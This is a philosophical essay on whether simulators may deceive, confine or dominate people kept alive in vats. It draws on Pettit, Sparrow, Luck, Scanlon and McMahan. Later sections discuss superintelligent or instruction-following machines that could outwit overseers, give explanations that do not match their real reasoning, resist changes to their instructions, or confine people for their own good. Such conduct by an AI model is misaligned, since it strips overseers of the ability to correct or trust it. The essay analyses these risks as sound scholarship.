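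Lies told to people with dementia are easier to defend than the simulators' because the illness can prevent a person from retaining the truth. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia asks where her husband is. If a nurse tells her that he died ten years ago, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, and an hour later she may ask again. The truth hurts her every time, and she can't remember it long enough to come to terms with it or act on it. A healthy adult who learns about the vats has to be told only once, and she can then be angry, talk to her friends, look through the goggles, and ask about leaving.

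Korsgaard's exception for people who cannot use their own reason therefore fits many of the people at the bus stop, but not the inhabitants in general. Even in the care home it has limits, because a resident may be unable to manage her money but still able to understand that her husband is dead, or she may understand it on a good morning but not in the evening. Instead of lying, the nurse could ask her what her husband was like, which might comfort her just as much.

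One point does carry over to competent adults. A resident's calm after a lie shows only that she believed it, and a nurse who takes it as proof that the lie did no harm is mistaken. To learn whether the resident would object to such lies, somebody would have to ask her, preferably while her illness was still mild. Simulators could make the same mistake on a larger scale if they took a contented population as proof that nobody would mind the deception.

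The simulation will also have people with dementia. A woman of seventy-four may forget what she learned at school about the vats and become frightened whenever someone mentions them. Her family could reasonably stop mentioning them out of kindness, but that wouldn't justify keeping her neighbours in ignorance.

### Erasing memories at the door

The scientists might also erase people's memories as they enter, so that nobody has to live with the memory of the world ending. Doing this without people's consent is worse than an ordinary lie, because it also takes away the memories that would be their best evidence of the deception. A woman whose memory is erased also forgets the sister who refused to come and was left outside. She loses whatever she knew about growing wheat in real soil, knowledge her descendants will one day need.

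Some people would ask to be deceived, as Cypher does in *The Matrix*. Korsgaard considers in a note whether a person can agree to this in advance. She thinks you can certainly agree to remain uninformed. For example, you could tell your doctor not to say if you are fatally ill, even if you ask. But if you do ask, you will remember the arrangement and won't know whether to trust the answer.

Memory erasure removes that obstacle, because Cypher would forget the arrangement too. He could agree today to exactly what will happen to him and be fully deceived tomorrow. *Respectful Lying* (2016) argues, against Korsgaard, that a lie to an innocent and generally competent person can sometimes respect her autonomy, and a lie that someone has asked for seems likely to be such a lie. But Cypher could never withdraw his request, because even if he came to hate his new life, he would not know that there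 was another one to ask for. A simulator who had promised to keep the secret would then have to leave him miserable or break the promise, and should tell him so before erasing his memory.

Cypher's request may be wrong even if he never regrets it. The philosopher Donald Wilson bases his account of deception on Kant's discussion of self-deception, and so on respect for a person's inner freedom. Cypher's request is hard to defend on such an account, because he has betrayed his friends and wants to become someone who doesn't have to think about it. A widow who asks to forget the sound of her husband suffocating is not avoiding any judgement on herself. It would be harsh to refuse her, provided she keeps her other memories of him.

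Her request is also easier to grant in a shared simulation. If she forgets one terrible night, her neighbours need only be tactful. If a man asks to forget that he is in a simulation, everyone he meets will have to keep it from him, including his granddaughter when she comes home from school with the goggles, and none of them agreed to do that. The simulators could move everyone who wants to forget into a separate simulation, where nobody would have to pretend. But children born there would not have asked to forget, so the simulators would have to tell them the truth, and the children would probably tell their parents.

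## Whether people can be free under a kind keeper

Suppose the simulators are honest, and every child in the simulation learns about the vats at school. The simulators can still change the weather, the physics and what people inside see. They may never use this power badly, or at all, but the people inside couldn't stop them if they did. Whether those people are free depends on whether freedom is about how others treat them or about what others could do to them.

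### Pryor's contented slaves

Pryor concludes that one bad thing about life in the film's Matrix is the lack of political freedom. Political freedom meets his three conditions: people inside really value it, a simulated substitute is not good enough for them, and they only seem to have it. Steak fails the second condition because most people probably want only the experience of eating it, and friendship fails the third because people in the Matrix have real friends. The phrase "being in charge of our own lives" plausibly means the same inside as outside, and the people in the pods are not in charge of theirs.

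The energy farming doesn't bother him much. As far as the film shows, the machines may take only energy that people weren't using, and people may live longer and healthier lives in the pods than they would in the wild. He is more bothered by how little control people have over their future. Someone who wants to open a restaurant or become a famous actor can probably do so. Someone who wants to change society will lose all her progress if, as he guesses, the machines keep resetting the calendar. Computer scientists' attempts to create artificial intelligence would keep failing, because the machines would not want a second war or a benevolent AI that sided with the humans. The machines would probably also disconnect or reprogram anyone planning a genocide, so not every ambition they block is a loss.

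Kind simulators wouldn't reset history or sabotage research, so much of this complaint doesn't apply to them. Pryor allows that a Matrix without enslavement might not be so bad, but he doesn't say whether kindness would be enough to end the enslavement. One remark suggests it wouldn't. He says people don't want other intelligent agents deciding their future for them, "especially" when those agents care most about their energy farms. That implies he would still object, though less strongly, to agents with better priorities. Vasiliou's scientists care most about the survival of the species, which could also conflict with what people inside want, for example if they wanted fewer children.

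### The slave with a kind master

On one view, a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with her choices. This is freedom as *non-interference*, the most familiar form of what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. An inhabitant whose simulators leave her alone is free of them on this view. The rival view is freedom as *non-domination*, on which she is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with her at will. Philosophers call it republican, after the Roman republic and its later admirers, and its leading defender today is Philip Pettit. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that:

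1. it could interfere with the other,
2. it could do so arbitrarily, and
3. this would affect at least some of the choices open to the other.

Power is arbitrary in this sense if the people subject to it don't control it, so nothing forces whoever holds it to respect their interests as they see them. It doesn't have to be used at random.

Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. In a conversation in the online magazine Persuasion, he describes a master so gentle and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave does as he likes in almost everything, but the Romans still thought such a slave unfree because he had a master.

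The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods. As he gets better at staying in favour, his master interferes with him less, so on the non-interference view he is becoming freer. Most people would say he is only getting better at handling his master. The same entry describes a colony whose imperial rulers hardly bother to govern it. The colonists revolt successfully and set up a government that passes rather more laws. On the non-interference view, they are less free after independence than before.

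Under Pettit's definition, good treatment does not remove domination. Domination is a capacity, and a person who uses it kindly, or never uses it, still has it. Simulators who have never altered anything therefore dominate the inhabitants as long as they could start tomorrow and nobody inside could prevent it. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of freedom, which requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without penalty.

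The simulators' power is also wider than a slaveholder's. A slaveholder controls where a slave goes and what work he does, but simulators also create the world their people see, including the sky. If they can edit memories as well, it is hard to think of any choice they couldn't influence.

### Whether unused power matters

William Paley may have been the first to object, in 1785, that non-domination is only secure non-interference. Two hypothetical simulations illustrate the objection. In one, the operators want to meddle but are locked out, and each year they have a one in a thousand chance of getting past the locks. In the other, the operators have full access but are so kind that the yearly chance of their meddling is also one in a thousand. The inhabitants face the same risk in both, so it may seem odd to call only the first group free.

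According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans aim to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. This states the difference without showing why it matters. A better reason to care is that people in the second simulation are safe only while the operators remain well disposed, so they have reason to flatter the operators and keep complaints to themselves. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", free people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, and people with kind operators may not be able to do so. It is also hard to believe that the risk would stay equal over the whole stay. If each set of operators serves for thirty years, 100,000 years will need more than 3,300 sets, and each must be as kind as the last.

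The eyeball test doesn't work if the simulators are hidden. Sparrow says the test shows whether people feel dominated, but shows whether they *are* dominated only if they have an accurate sense of their relationships. People who have never heard of the simulators can't fear them, so they might all look one another in the eye while the simulators hold more power over them than any Roman master had.

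Non-domination isn't all that people want, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community that regulates its members' lives in every detail, always by known and properly controlled rules. No one there is dominated, but few people would want to live there. Similarly, the inhabitants of a simulation could fully control their operators and still vote for rules that restrict their own lives, such as a compulsory bedtime.

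### Limits that nobody imposes

Vasiliou is less worried than Pryor about involuntary limits, because nature already imposes so many on everyone. In the Warner Bros. version of his essay, he considers what it would take to escape them. If God set the limits, people would have to plead with him successfully or defeat him. If the limits come from the laws of nature, people would have to learn to rewrite those laws. Vasiliou isn't sure people should be trusted with that freedom. Given what they have done with power so far, he ends by hoping that they remain enslaved and deceived by something for a long time to come.

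Republican theorists reply that only an agent can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes domination as usually a power over other people, with master and slave as the most obvious case. Pettit counts only intentional interference, so gravity, which has no intentions, can limit a person without dominating her. In his early work he said that someone else's arbitrary power "compromises" a person's freedom, while a mere lack of means or opportunity "conditions" it.

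This distinction affects what a woman who breaks her leg can reasonably ask, even though the leg hurts just as much either way. If she falls off a cliff on Earth, there is nobody she can ask for weaker gravity. In the simulation, somebody chose how strong gravity is and perhaps could change it, so she can ask why they didn't make the fall softer. She can ask the same about hard winters and old age. The more control the simulators keep, the less they can excuse a limit by comparing it with nature.

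The comparison works better if the scientists give up control. Suppose they lock the program, destroy the tools for editing it, and die. If the machine is only a mechanism, nobody can then interfere in the inhabitants' choices at will, so by Pettit's definition nobody dominates them, although a decision by people long dead confines them for life. A republican could accept this and call the confinement a limit like gravity, though possibly a very bad one. But the lock would also prevent anyone from correcting mistakes. If the scientists had accidentally left a painful disease in the program, 4,000 generations would suffer from it. The inhabitants might well prefer an operator they could control to no operator.

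### Sparrow's argument about superintelligent machines

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of a future in which computers had control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about such machines hope to make them friendly, so that they care about human welfare. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that this would not be enough. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replied to him in the same journal, *AI & Society*, and set out his argument in numbered premises. Slightly condensed, they are:

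1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence, meaning a friendly machine far more intelligent than people, would have that capacity.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The second and third premises apply Pettit's view of freedom, and few people would deny the first before seeing what it implies. Most of Sparrow's argument defends the fourth, because a friendly machine might seem to have no arbitrary power. Sparrow considers several ways this could be true.

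If the machine interfered only when it was in people's interests, it would be a benevolent dictator, and people would still be like pets with a kind owner. It might instead ask people what they wanted and do it, like a very efficient civil service. Sparrow replies that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens and give them reasons, and they must be able to stop it if those reasons don't convince them, by overthrowing it if necessary. People who worry about superintelligence assume that it could outwit anyone who tried to stop it.

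The designers might also guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow answers that people would still depend on the machine's wishes as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it were incapable of wanting to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would be a genuine agent. Making its desires permanent would also lock in its idea of what was good for people, which might be mistaken.

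Sparrow concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider it. But he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they see the prospect as a threat and not a promise. A planet where nobody can survive is a plausible example. A woman could therefore accept all of Sparrow's premises and still let a machine connect her to a vat, knowing that she was giving up her freedom in order to stay alive.

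### Luck's reply

Luck asks what happens to the argument if "God" replaces "a friendly superintelligence". He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as an agent who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God might interfere only for people's good, and might consult them first, but they could not overthrow him or look him in the eye as equals. Sparrow's reasons all seem to apply to this God too. Anyone who would like there to be a God, even without believing in one, therefore has to reject one of the premises.

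The comparison also weakens Sparrow's doubt about agency. A perfectly good God cannot have immoral desires, yet people don't usually conclude that he isn't an agent. Most people also couldn't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents.

Luck rejects the first premise. He imagines that humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent and fearful, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxuries. If the machine can never act against human interests, humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. If it can, it stops them. The second outcome is better, even though the machine dominates people. Luck infers that people should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free, which means having as much freedom as possible while leaving an agent who would interfere only when it was right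 able to do so.

Luck finds some support for this in family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, though as little as possible, because removing all of parents' unchecked power would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care. Luck takes this to show only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children. He isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people.

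His two futures show that people can be better off overall with a master than without one. But domination may still be a loss in both cases, as Sparrow says, even though the alternative is worse. The example is also persuasive partly because the reader knows how each future ends. People who have to decide whether to accept a keeper don't know that, and they should also imagine a third future in which an equally powerful machine mistakenly stops them from doing something good.

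Preventing an atrocity does not require unchecked power either. The police can stop a murderer without being above the law, and an operator who answers to a court could disconnect a man planning a genocide just as effectively as the film's machines could. People can wish that God existed without having to build him, but the builders of a simulation decide how much power its keeper will have, and they would have to defend giving it more than the rescue requires.

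### Safeguards on the operators

Pettit's definition suggests ways to limit the simulators' power. The builders could leave out certain tools, such as one for editing memories. They could also prevent the operators from interfering in certain choices, such as whom people marry. But the operators will need some power to mend the vats and correct faults in the program, and that power is arbitrary unless something controls it.

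The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two accounts of what makes power non-arbitrary. On the *procedural* account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules known to everyone concerned reliably control it. On the *democratic* account, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, directly or through others. Pettit's example of such control is Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her a drink, he is following her instructions, so he doesn't dominate her.

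Public rules are the simplest safeguard. The operators might publish rules that allow them to repair faults but forbid them to alter anyone's memories or punish criticism. Somebody else has to be able to enforce these rules, because a rule the operators can drop whenever it becomes inconvenient does not constrain them. Well-enforced rules would satisfy the procedural account. They would not satisfy Pettit if the operators had written them alone, because even a rule that anyone who complains will spend a week in total darkness could be public and reliably enforced. Simulators who hide the simulation fail on either account, since nobody inside can know the rules or help make them.

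Giving the inhabitants binding votes on the program comes much closer to what Pettit wants. They could vote to remove cancer or to have milder winters. They could also bind themselves in advance, as Andrea does, by telling the operators never to wake everybody at less than a year's notice, even if a frightened majority demanded it. But 600,000 people could vote to give the other 400,000 a permanent winter. Pettit requires that people from every part of society be able to challenge a decision, so a minority would need somewhere to contest the vote and a fair chance of winning.

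The operators also run the world in which the vote takes place, so they could show every voter a false count. Independent inspectors could prevent this, but only if they went outside. An inspector who stays connected will see whatever control room the operators choose to show her. She has to wake up and examine the real machine with her own instruments, and someone other than the operators must appoint her. Even then, inspection alone gives the inhabitants no control, because an inspector who finds that the operators have been deleting complaints can only report it. Without her, though, the inhabitants would have to trust the operators about the rules and the votes.

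The power to replace the operators comes closest to Sparrow's last resort. *Digital Domination* describes republican freedom as a kind of "antipower", a reciprocal power over those who govern. People in vats would find it hard to acquire any, because they can't surround the control room as citizens can surround a palace, and the operators they want to dismiss control their air. They would need allies outside. For example, the machine could be designed to accept no change to the program unless a second person turned a separate key. The inhabitants would elect the keyholder, and the operators would have no power over her.

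Such a key would let its holder block a particular change before it happens, which elections could not do. People who choose new operators every five years still have masters in between. A usable way out would also help, because people who can leave depend less on whoever runs the place.

None of these four safeguards satisfies Pettit's conditions alone, but together they probably could, about as well as a decent democracy does. The rules would define what the operators may do, the inhabitants would make and contest those rules, inspectors would check that the operators obeyed them, and the inhabitants could dismiss operators who didn't. The keyholder might still conspire with the operators, but non-domination comes in degrees, and no actual state has removed that kind of risk either.

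### Whether a machine could be bound by them

All this assumes that the operators are not much more capable than the people checking on them. Modern states delegate much discretion to experts on the same assumption. Congress lets the Federal Reserve set interest rates, and on the republican view this doesn't reduce anyone's freedom as long as the bank remains answerable for its goals and methods. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that such institutions avoid dominating people, insofar as they do, because people can still monitor, contest and override them. If the domination comes from the gap in ability rather than the institution's design, the usual republican reforms would not remove it. The paper adds that Pettit's theory was never meant to explain what contesting a decision would involve in that situation.

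The safeguards look much weaker against a superintelligent keeper. It might persuade voters of almost anything, and inspectors might not understand what they saw. The keyholder would be a safeguard only until the keeper found an argument that convinced her to turn the key. Hardwired limits could satisfy the procedural account if everyone knew what they were and had good reason to believe they would hold, but they would not satisfy Pettit, because nobody subject to them could change them. A superintelligence might promise to obey every vote and keep that promise for 100,000 years, but on Sparrow's argument people would still be subject to its will.

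However, keeping people alive in vats may not require a superintelligence. Vasiliou's description of his machine doesn't imply that it is cleverer than the people inside. If it is only a mechanism, it doesn't dominate anyone, and what matters is who can reprogram it. The inhabitants could then use all four safeguards, if some of them understood the program. Over 4,000 generations they might easily forget how it worked, and an ordinary machine that nobody understood would be almost as hard to correct as a superintelligent one. They would have to keep training engineers who could read the program, even in centuries when nothing went wrong.

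## Whether good intentions make it permissible

Safeguards limit what operators can do, whatever their intentions. People who defend a protective simulation often appeal instead to the simulators' intention to save lives. We can see how much that intention can justify by comparing two simulations that differ only in their simulators' intentions.

Suppose the air fails on two identical planets. On each, a small group in a sealed station has one night to connect a million sleeping people to a machine that runs a simulated world, and succeeds. A resting adult gives off roughly a hundred watts of heat, so each machine must shed about 100 megawatts, which the group pipes into its station. On the first planet, the group are *rescuers*, who built the machine to save people and use the heat because it is there. On the second, they are *farmers*, who built it for the heat. The farmers know it will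 also save lives, but they wouldn't have built it for that. People in both simulations live the same lives for the same number of years, and nobody loses any energy she would have used.

Most readers will think worse of the farmers. They may believe that what the farmers do is wrong, or only that the farmers are bad people doing something permissible. Or they may suspect that the farmers will do something dreadful later, even if the example rules this out. According to Moschella, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff thinks that the usual examples of intention making an act wrong also differ in other ways, and sees no difference in permissibility when only the intention differs. Anyone who thinks that only the farmers act wrongly has to disagree with him.

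### Confinement as a means or a side effect

The traditional reason for thinking that intention matters is the *doctrine of double effect*. It holds that someone may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even if causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* notes that Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for it. He argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if:

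1. the act itself is good, or at least indifferent;
2. the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
4. there is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The entry suggests also requiring the agent to try to minimise the harm and consider less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer argued that this can require agents to accept extra risks themselves.

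The rescuers seem to have a grave enough reason, and connecting someone to life support is at least morally neutral in itself. The condition about means is harder to apply. The vat saves a woman by enclosing her, so her enclosure looks like the means of saving her. The rescuers could reply that they only want her to breathe clean air, and that her being unable to walk about is an unwelcome consequence. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*, because some harms are so close to the means that it is hard to say whether the agent intends them too.

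Part of the answer depends on whether people can leave. Suppose anyone can open her own vat with a command from inside the simulation. The vats still save everyone who stays, so the plan does not involve holding anyone captive. If the rescuers disable the command, they need a further reason, which might be that opening one vat would let poisoned air into the next. Locking a woman in would then be a means of protecting her neighbours, and she would be harmed for their sake.

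Even with the lid unlocked, a person in a vat cannot use her body, and the rescuers seem to impose this on her as a means of saving her. But if that were enough to forbid the rescue, it would also forbid amputating a leg to save a patient's life. A parent may throw a child out of a burning building, deliberately exposing him to a risk of death because the fire poses a greater one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that double effect cannot explain why such rescues are permissible, since the rescuer intends to impose the risk.

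A better explanation, which also came up in the discussion of the lesser evil, is that the harm and the benefit fall on the same person. Kamm argues that even ending someone's life can benefit her if it spares her a worse life. She adds that this doesn't settle whether ending her life is permissible. The same is true of the vats, because a person may have refused the benefit.

Warren Quinn proposed a different version of the doctrine, based on what he called *direct agency*: deliberately involving people in something that harms them in order to further a purpose through their involvement. He thought that direct agency needs a larger benefit to justify it than harm done in other ways. The farmers engage in direct agency because they need warm bodies. The rescuers do too, because their plan works only if people are in the vats, even though their purpose is to benefit those people.

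Readers can also easily settle the question just by choosing their words. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. A reader who calls captivity a side effect of the rescuers' plan but a means in the farmers' plan may only be showing that she prefers the rescuers.

### Thomson and Scanlon on intention

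Judith Jarvis Thomson compared two pilots fighting in a just war. Each can drop the same bombs on the same military facility, which stands next to a children's hospital. The *tactical bomber* wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The *terror bomber* wants the children to die so that their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering. If a pilot asked in advance whether he may drop the bombs, Thomson thought it would be a "queer performance" to tell him that it depends on what he intends. The reasons for and against the raid are facts about the world, such as how many people it will kill and whether it will help win the war.

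If a million people were about to suffocate, it would be just as odd to tell an engineer to examine her motives before switching on the machine. Thomson also described a doctor who dislikes a dying patient and enjoys the thought that the painkiller he needs will kill him. The doctor has a serious moral fault, but it doesn't follow that giving him the drug is impermissible. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon adds that the patient shouldn't have to wait until a doctor with better intentions comes on duty. For the same reason, the people on the farmers' planet shouldn't have to wait for a kinder crew.

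Scanlon thinks intention seems to matter because people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to judge afterwards how somebody decided. If a man breaks a promise in order to make money, we can criticise him for putting profit first, but breaking the promise was wrong because he had made it.

Scanlon applies this to a patient who will die without a drug that the hospital has in stock. If the patient dies, his organs could save five other people. It would be wrong to withhold the drug for that reason. Scanlon's explanation is that the doctor has a duty to treat the patient, and that this duty has no exception for cases where the patient's organs would be useful. The more obvious explanation is that the doctor would be intending the patient's death.

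The same argument applies to heat as to organs. Suppose the air has recovered, but the farmers keep a woman in her vat because she helps to warm their station. They have a duty to let her out, even though her heat is useful to them. Rescuers who left her there because they couldn't be bothered to open the vat would violate the same duty.

Intentions still affect what Scanlon calls the *meaning* of an act. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010), a critical notice of Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008), quotes his definition of meaning as the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to act for the reason he does. For example, a Mafioso who pays for his dinner one evening only because he feels like showing off acts permissibly, since he owes the money, but he shows the restaurant owner no respect. Similarly, a woman on the first planet can be grateful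 that somebody wanted her to live. If she learns, on the second planet, that she was saved for the sake of a hundred watts, she has good reason to be colder towards the people who saved her, even if they acted permissibly.

Scanlon also accepts that intentions sometimes affect permissibility indirectly. It would be wrong to let a friend keep confiding in you if you were secretly planning to put his troubles in a comic novel, because he is talking to you only because he assumes you sympathise. Similarly, if the farmers had time to ask for volunteers, and people agreed to enter because they thought the crew cared what happened to them, the farmers would be wrong to accept their trust. The basic wrong would be taking advantage of the volunteers' mistake, and the farmers could avoid it by telling them about the heat.

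### The defenders' reply

Jeff McMahan defends the older view in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009). He replies that nobody has to decide what to do by inspecting his own mind. A person who is still deciding may not have a settled intention to inspect. But the terror bomber already knows why he wants to drop the bombs, so he can sensibly ask whether he may drop them for that reason, and the answer is no.

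Thomson's hardest case for this view is Alfred, who wants his sick wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Surely he may give it to her. McMahan agrees that Alfred may give her the cure, but not with the intention of killing her. Scanlon objects that questions of permissibility apply only to things people can choose, and that people can't choose what they see as a reason. McMahan answers with a man who could easily save a stranger but doesn't see her need as a reason to help. It is plainly wrong for him to let her die, but if Scanlon were right, it couldn't be wrong, because the man couldn't choose to save her.

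McMahan's main argument is that people would have to give up other common beliefs if they stopped thinking that intention matters. Most people believe that terrorism is almost always wrong but that some wars are justified, even though wars also kill innocent people, and intention explains the difference simply. Scanlon instead argues that a military advantage can justify an exception to the rule against killing civilians, but frightening people cannot. McMahan tests this with a country that will surrender automatically if public support for its unjust war falls below a certain level. A bomber kills enough of the war's supporters to push support below that level. Because he doesn't need to frighten anybody, McMahan argues that Scanlon's account would have to allow the raid, although most people would condemn it. McMahan concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, he might not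 think of including intention.

In a smaller example from Lillehammer, I truthfully tell your friends that the judges threw you out of the first round of a talent competition, only to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks that my aim is part of what makes this the kind of act it is, and that anyone who recognises it as humiliation already knows what is wrong with it. An operator could similarly use a good rule to call a woman in to explain herself because he enjoys watching her worry about her air supply. His enjoyment seems to affect the morality of what he does as well as our opinion of him.

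This is a good argument that intention sometimes matters, but it doesn't show that the farmers' intention makes their rescue wrong. The two sides also disagree less about the farmers than one might expect. McMahan thinks we have comparatively little reason to prevent an act that is wrong only because of its intention. He thinks we should encourage Alfred to give his wife the cure, even though he would be trying to murder her. In the same way, if a government had only the farmers to send, it could permissibly send them. Neither side would let a million people suffocate because the crew had bad motives.

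### Mixed motives and careless builders

Real simulators would probably have several motives. Pryor charitably guesses that the machines in the film take only spare energy and that people live longer in the pods, except on the rare occasions when an Agent takes over somebody's body and gets it killed. Suppose a crew never gets anyone killed this way, and wants both to save people and to heat its station.

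McMahan holds that people must avoid acting for wrongful reasons but need not act for the best one. A man who refrains from stealing only because he fears prison does nothing wrong. Wanting heat that nobody else needs isn't wrongful either, so the crew passes this test, though it would fail a stricter one that required everyone to act for the best reason. Even the farmers may pass McMahan's test, provided that they want only the heat and would never have put anyone who didn't need a vat into one.

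If the farmers would have taken people from a healthy planet just as readily, they were willing to enslave people who didn't need rescuing, and the poisoned air only made this easier. Defenders of double effect can say that this makes the farmers' intention wrongful. It is less clear what they should say about a crew that wants to save people and also looks forward to owning them. They might ask whether the crew would have acted without the prospect of ownership, but people may not know this even about themselves.

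Scanlon's view is easier to apply here. On his view, permissibility depends on whether people needed rescuing, whether taking the heat leaves them worse off, and whether they can leave. The crew's mixed motives affect how much thanks they deserve.

Builders can also have excellent motives and still be careless, like those who never opened the reports of clean air. They intend only the good effect, but the doctrine of double effect does not excuse them, because they haven't looked for a less harmful alternative.

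*Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect* describes Scanlon as basing permissibility on what the agent should have known, and argues that it depends instead on what the agent actually believes. These views roughly match Parfit's evidence-relative and belief-relative senses of "wrong". Judging the careless builders only by their beliefs seems much too kind, though a defender of that view could still say they acted wrongly earlier, when they knew there were reports and didn't read them.

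Good intentions are therefore not enough to make a simulation permissible on either side's view. McMahan observes that few people have ever thought a good intention could make an impermissible act permissible. The traditional claim is that a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Simulators who say in their defense that they meant well have at best shown that their intentions didn't make the simulation impermissible.

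### Who will open the doors

Even if an intention never made an act wrong by itself, it would still be evidence about what a person will do. Lillehammer reports that Scanlon calls this the *predictive significance* of intentions. The rescuers and the farmers behave identically while the air is poisonous, because keeping people in the vats serves both purposes. Once the air recovers, the rescuers have achieved what they wanted, but the farmers still have a reason to keep people in the vats, because they would lose their heating by releasing them.

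In an invented example, a woman enters a simulation at thirty and would live to eighty whether rescuers or farmers run it. The air will recover in twenty years. If there is a 95% chance that the rescuers will let her out then, and she otherwise stays for life, she will spend an average of 21.5 years in the vat. If the chance is 10% with the farmers, the average is 47 years. A council choosing a crew should therefore choose the rescuers. For the council, the crew's intentions are facts about the world, like the condition of the pumps, so Thomson could give the same advice without telling anyone to examine their own intentions.

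The motives could lead to different treatment well before the air recovers. Keeping an old woman alive may take more energy than she gives off, in which case the rescuers would have a reason to look after her and the farmers would not. The farmers also have no reason to spend resources on air sensors. Pryor makes the general point that what is good for the machines' energy farms "may not correlate well" with what is good for people. The original comparison assumes that everything turns out the same, but nobody deciding whether to enter could know that.

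Kindness doesn't perfectly predict whether simulators will release people either. Farmers who keep people in vats for their heat might release them immediately if they were given a better heater. Rescuers who have grown fond of the people in their care may keep finding reasons to think the air outside isn't safe enough, and nobody can offer them a substitute for those people. Rescuers whose main concern is the survival of the species might want to wait until a colony outside had lasted for several generations. People therefore need to know what the simulators would count as having finished the job.

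They shouldn't rely on being told that the crew's intentions are good, since farmers can say the same things as rescuers. They would learn more by asking the crew to accept a condition that would be a serious loss to farmers but a minor one to rescuers. For example, the crew could agree to let the inspectors from the previous section read the air sensors, and to let the keyholder open the vats once the readings had been good for a year. Rescuers should be willing to agree to this before anyone goes in. Farmers would lose their heating on a date they couldn't control, so they would probably try to delay agreeing.

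## What changes when machines are the simulators

The farmers delay because they want to stay warm, so their delay reveals their motive. A machine might not need the heat or have any motive that people would recognise. Pryor doesn't compare his benevolent machines with equally benevolent people, and that comparison depends on how much the machine decides.

An *executor* carries out a plan that people have made. An *interpreter* receives a general instruction, such as "protect human lives", and concludes that a simulation is the way to follow it. A *decider* has no instruction on the matter and concludes that people should live in a simulation.

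Vasiliou's machine is an executor, which follows its scientists' plan after they die. The scientists chose the vats, the simulated world and the conditions for waking everyone. The machine may go on feeding the people in the vats if, and only if, the scientists were entitled to connect them. People can also check the reasons for the plan, because the scientists could write them down. The main danger is that nobody will be able to revise the plan. For example, the scientists might have installed a timer set for 100,000 years instead of an air sensor. If the air recovers after 60,000 years, a human operator might notice, but the machine will keep everyone in the vats for another 40,000 years, during which about 530 million people will be born there needlessly.

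A machine that interprets its instructions could cope if the air became clean early, but it might also surprise the people who instructed it. If a town council tells an engineer to stop people drowning in the river, he is allowed to put up railings but not to lock everyone indoors, even though that would also prevent drownings. Similarly, people who tell a machine to protect lives have not authorised it to put them in vats. To check its reasons, they would have to find out how it got from the instruction to the vats, and its explanation may not describe what actually produced the decision. Correcting it may also be difficult, because a machine that takes "protect human lives" literally has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change the instruction, since the new one might protect fewer lives.

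Pryor's benevolent machines are deciders, since nobody asked them to build anything. Nobody seems to have elected Vasiliou's scientists either, and a passer-by needs no official position to pull a sleeping man out of a burning house. If the air failed overnight, a machine could have the same permission as anyone else to connect people until it could ask them. But Pryor's machines face no emergency. As with Korsgaard's stolen vote, they could wrong people by acting on an opinion of what is good for those people, even if the opinion was correct.

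A machine that decides for itself is also harder to stop than the scientists would be. The scientists need welders, nurses and electricians to build a million vats, and anyone who thinks the plan is monstrous can refuse to help. A machine that controls its own factories needs nobody's agreement. The scientists will be dead within a century, while the machine could hold the same view of what is good for people for all 100,000 years. If it is far cleverer than people, they may be unable to assess its reasons or correct it, which is Sparrow's worry about domination.

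### An instruction to guard people from harm

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) is about machines that interpret an instruction to protect people. Underhill sells household robots in a small town, where a rival shop opens and offers "humanoids". They follow a rule they call the Prime Directive, which is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The humanoids ask Underhill to sign over his business in exchange for their services. When he refuses, one tells him he has no choice, because people no longer need to look after themselves. Later he drives through a red light, and a humanoid politely explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

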